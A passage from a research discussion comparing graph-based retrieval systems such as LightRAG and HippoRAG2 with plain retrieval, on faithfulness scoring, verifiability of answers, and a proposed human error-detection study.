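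Creative tasks ask the model to go beyond its sources, so they are an odd choice for measuring faithfulness. Prompt length may also affect the score, because a claim is more likely to match something in LightRAG's long prompt than in the short one from plain retrieval. But a reader checking the claim would have much more text to search. If the retrieved text includes summaries or descriptions written by a model, an answer can be faithful to them and still contradict the documents.

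Graphs therefore help most with questions whose evidence is scattered across passages that a search for the question's own words would miss. HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG do well on such questions, and because they give the model ordinary passages, readers can check the answers as they would with plain retrieval. Community summaries seem most useful for broad questions about a whole collection, where a varied overview matters more than tracing each sentence to its source. For single facts, plain retrieval usually does about as well with less computation.

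None of these comparisons tested whether a graph makes answers easier to verify. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some of the answers from both kinds of system, then recording how many errors people catch and how long they take.
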